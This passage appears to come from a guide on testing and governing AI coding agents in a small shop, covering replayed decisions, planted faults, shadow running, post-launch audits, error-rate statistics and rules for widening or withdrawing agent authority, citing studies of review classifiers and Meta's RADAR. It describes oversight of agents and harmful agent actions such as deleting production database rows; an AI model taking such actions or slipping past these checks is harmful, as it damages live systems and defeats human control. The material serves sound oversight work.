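Pausing work is usually low-risk, but reversing a change or replacing it with the person's own choice may not be. If the data owner wrongly orders the shop back to the old database structure, that is another database change with the same risks as the first, so it should go through the same trial on a copy. The shop could let anyone on the team pause the agents but let only the responsible person resume the work, reverse it or choose something else. If two people disagree, the work stays paused until they or someone above them settles it.

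Pausing an agent can be unsafe. If attackers are already using a flaw in the refund code, stopping the agent that is repairing it leaves customers exposed. The team should decide beforehand what a stop does in such cases. For example, it could switch refunds off until a person has looked at the repair.

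## Testing an allocation and revising it

The shop's cost comparison used assumed error rates, and most of the experiments described so far used other people's tasks. Before the shop relies on its allocation, it should test each route on its own decisions. It can replay past decisions, plant known faults, have agents make trial decisions alongside the people whose decisions take effect, and audit a sample of decisions after launch.

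### Replaying past decisions

In a replay, the team restores the code to its state before an old decision and puts the same question to each route. It then compares the answers with what happened. The test suggested earlier for the database agent was a replay of past database changes. The agents must not have access to later commits or bug reports, where they could look up the answer.

OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a test at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Datadog rebuilt pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review each one as if it were new. In more than 10 cases, about 22%, the engineers responsible for the incident said the feedback would have made a difference. Human reviewers had let all of these changes through, so Codex added something to human review.

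However, the engineers knew what had gone wrong, so a relevant comment looks more decisive than it might have at the time. Every replayed change had contributed to an incident, so the test can't show how often the reviewer would block a harmless change, and a reviewer that objected to everything might have done well.

DoorDash, a delivery company, includes harmless changes in DashBench, its test for AI code reviewers. A model assesses whether the reviewers' findings are real, and people inspect evidence to calibrate the model. DoorDash chose cases partly for their difficulty, which helps in comparing reviewers but means the error rates may not match those in ordinary work.

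### Planting known faults

A small shop's history may contain only a few serious mistakes. The team can create more test cases by planting faults in copies of ordinary changes, such as a script that drops the wrong column or code that lets any employee refund $500. The reviewers, human or automatic, shouldn't know which changes contain a fault, and the copies must never reach the live system.

Reviewers need to be able to recognise a planted fault from what they can see. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game with 40,000 plays. Some of its commands were ambiguous because the danger depended on how the user had set up the computer. Players missed about a third of the threats, whereas Anthropic's paid testers missed more than four-fifths. The game wasn't a controlled study, but the difference is a good reason to test the shop's own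 reviewers rather than rely on either figure.

Someone who didn't write the agents' instructions should choose the faults. Otherwise, the test may contain only problems the instructions already cover.

### Deciding without effect

Replays and planted faults use prepared cases. Shadow running gives agents the same live questions as the people who decide, and records the agents' answers without acting on them. It also shows how the agents handle vague requests and missing information.

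As with the refund rule, the person should decide before seeing the agent's answer. If the data owner and the agent disagree, the owner isn't necessarily right. A third person who doesn't know who gave which answer should judge the disagreements and some of the cases where both agreed.

Shadow running can't show how an agent would deal with the consequences of its own choices, because the person's decision determines what happens next.

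### Auditing after launch

Once the agents' decisions take effect, the shop should check a random sample of them, including ones nobody complained about. It should check every decision in classes where a mistake would be serious.

Anthropic graded the harm in its flagged sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. A reversible change to a local file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible damage to the whole company scored 10. The shop could use a similar scale and record whether the owner had requested the action, so that it doesn't blame the agent for following instructions. A random sample would include harm that no safety system had flagged.

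### Choosing a fair comparison

A discussion should do better than its best single member and better than independent votes that cost the same. Pappu and colleagues recommend the comparison with the best member. On their five benchmarks, teams that didn't know who the expert was scored 2 to 14 percentage points higher than a majority vote but lower than their best single model, so a comparison with the vote alone would have made the discussion look worthwhile.

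That experiment gave the vote and the discussion different budgets. At the shop's assumed prices, a $5 discussion costs as much as ten answers at $0.50 each, so the shop should compare it with a vote among nine agents, the largest odd number that $5 covers.

The shop should pick the best single agent using different cases from those it uses to compare that agent with the discussion. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and answer 40 questions, the highest of their three scores will average about 94% through luck alone. A discussion that is right 92% of the time would then seem worse than the best agent, although it is better than all three.

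People and an automatic check should review the same cases with the same information. The most useful figure is the number of faults that only people catch, because it measures what human review adds. In Anthropic's test, it was 6 out of 1,053. The test should also include harmless cases, since human review may be useful because it blocks fewer good changes than the automatic check does.

### How much a clean record proves

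Suppose the shop audits 300 decisions in one class and finds no harmful outcome. If the true rate of harm is *p* and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. This chance falls to 5% at

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.99%

The record therefore supports a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean decisions:

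| Decisions without harm | Rate of harm is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A shop that changes its database structure five times a month would need five years to collect 300 decisions. The decisions also have to resemble future ones. If all 300 come from quiet months, they are weak evidence about decisions made during the week of a big sale.

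For planted faults, suppose a reviewer catches 34 of 40, or 85%. The Wilson interval, used earlier for such ranges, is

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *r* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *r* = 0.85 and *n* = 40, this is (0.898 ± 0.121) / 1.096, or about 71% to 93%. The reviewer's missed harm rate could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 29%. If 20 of the next 1,000 changes are harmful, the reviewer might miss one of them or six. With 170 caught out of 200, the range for the catch rate narrows to 79–89%.

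Neither test can establish safety for rare, very costly errors. If an error occurs once in 1,000 decisions, there is a 74% chance that the shop will see none in 300 decisions. If that error costs $20 million, its expected cost is $20,000 per decision. To support a claim that the error rate is below one in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 decisions without an error, and the model would surely change before then. Planting such an error shows only whether a reviewer catches that version of it. The shop should therefore keep the agent's access to the old payment records closed, however well the agent does in tests.

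### Rerunning the cost comparison

The earlier comparison assumed that discussion was wrong 3% of the time and a person 2%, which made discussion the cheapest route for losses of $350 to $3,500. Measured results could change this considerably:

| Measured result | Single agent | Specialist | Discussion | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion is wrong 4% of the time | Below $100 | $100 to $1,925 | Never | Above $1,925 |
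| Person is wrong 5% of the time | Below $100 | $100 to $350 | Above $350 | Never |
| Both | Below $100 | Above $100 | Never | Never |

If discussion is wrong as often as the specialist, it is never the cheapest option, and the person becomes cheapest once a mistake would cost more than ($40 − $1.50) / (0.04 − 0.02) = $1,925. For the $2,000 database structure, the person is then cheapest at $80, but the specialist costs only $1.50 more, so a slightly different error rate would reverse the result.

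If human review is wrong as often as the single agent, cost can't justify it, even when losses are large. Only legitimacy, as with the refund rule, or better review can. For the database structure, the shop could give the data owner fewer requests and clearer evidence, then test again. If that lowered the owner's error rate from 5% to 3%, asking the owner would cost less than using the specialist whenever a mistake costs more than $3,850.

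The shop will struggle to measure such small differences. It would need about 5,300 cases for each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 3% and 4%. Giving both routes the same cases reduces the number to about 2,300 if both are wrong on the same 2% of them. When a reasonable test can't distinguish two routes and the possible loss is moderate, the shop should use the cheaper one.

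### More output, with quality uncertain

Companies tend to report how much work their agents finish, which doesn't show whether they allocated decisions well. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed users at three companies. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests in the morning, but the article doesn't say how good they were.

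At Gusto, a business technology company, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of session transcripts. The article treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at Anthropic's reported false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false block. Someone would have to check the blocked actions to find out how many were harmful.

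The exceptions these users make are more informative. A Gusto engineer checks each action himself when working on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Nuro engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' pull requests before they go out. All three withhold authority from the agent where a mistake would affect other people or live systems.

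He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer. From early 2025 to April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3. Causes other than AI may explain part of that increase. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46.

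Review changed as well:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but they couldn't keep up with the growth.

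The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study therefore shows higher output, but not whether it was safe for some changes to skip human review.

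*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar tendency in public code from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI use typically had a review rate about eight points lower than others. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on whether they used AI.

He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review and to monitor which code people no longer look at. Otherwise, a growing backlog can determine what people review.

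### Widening and withdrawing authority

Meta has detailed rules for this. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews code changes and merges those it classifies as low-risk. Many of these changes come from an agent that follows runbooks, which are standing instructions for one type of change, such as removing unused code.

Meta grants authority to each runbook separately, based on its record over the past 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reversals and few rejections by people, and produced a minimum number of merged changes. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook may merge per day and raises the limit for those with a good record. Approved changes wait for a set time before merging, so a person can still reject them. Meta can pause a type of automation after an incident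 and permanently block a runbook that caused one.

Meta later widened RADAR's authority from the 25% of changes with the lowest predicted risk to the lowest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, which should cause less trouble whoever reviews them. The paper also doesn't give separate safety figures for before and after the widening, so its results can't show that the extra authority was harmless. A stronger test would let a random half of the newly eligible changes skip human review and compare them with the rest.

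The shop could adopt these rules for each decision class:

| Evidence or event | The agent's authority in that class |
|---|---|
| It passes the replay and the planted faults | It decides without effect |
| It does at least as well as the current route in shadow running | It decides, but a person has a day to stop each action |
| An audit of 300 such decisions finds no serious harm | It decides, and a person audits a random sample |
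| Its model, tools or instructions change | It decides without effect until it passes the tests again |
| An audit finds six or more minor errors in 40 decisions | It moves back one step |
| It makes one serious error | It loses its authority immediately |

Success with function names doesn't count towards authority over the database. The third rule suits only classes with many similar decisions, where the loss from a mistake is bearable. In a class with few decisions, the person can still stop each action.

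An agent needs a fresh test when its model changes, because the old results came from a different agent. *Assay* (2026), a proposed system for tracking evidence about software, applies the same principle to code. When the code changes, nobody can rely on the old evidence until someone confirms it again. Even an improvement can create new mistakes. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier, the new version missed about 2% of the held-out attacks that the old one had caught. The shop should therefore keep its old test cases, and it should also add new ones that nobody has used to adjust the agent.

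The limit of six minor errors allows for bad luck. An agent with an acceptable true error rate of 5% would make six or more errors in 40 decisions only about 1.4% of the time.

A serious error should be enough to suspend a class of decisions without such a test. It shows that some protection failed, and until the team knows which one, the next action may fail in the same way. The estimated rate barely reflects this, since one harmful outcome in 300 decisions raises its upper limit only from about 1% to 1.6%. The team should define "serious" beforehand, for example as any loss of customer data or any payment it can't recover. It should also suspend other classes that depended on the same protection.

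When an agent loses its authority, it should produce fewer changes, or leave them on a branch, until the owner has time to review them properly. If the shop simply sent all of the agent's decisions to the owner, the two hundred extra requests a week would recreate the conditions in which people approve without reading.
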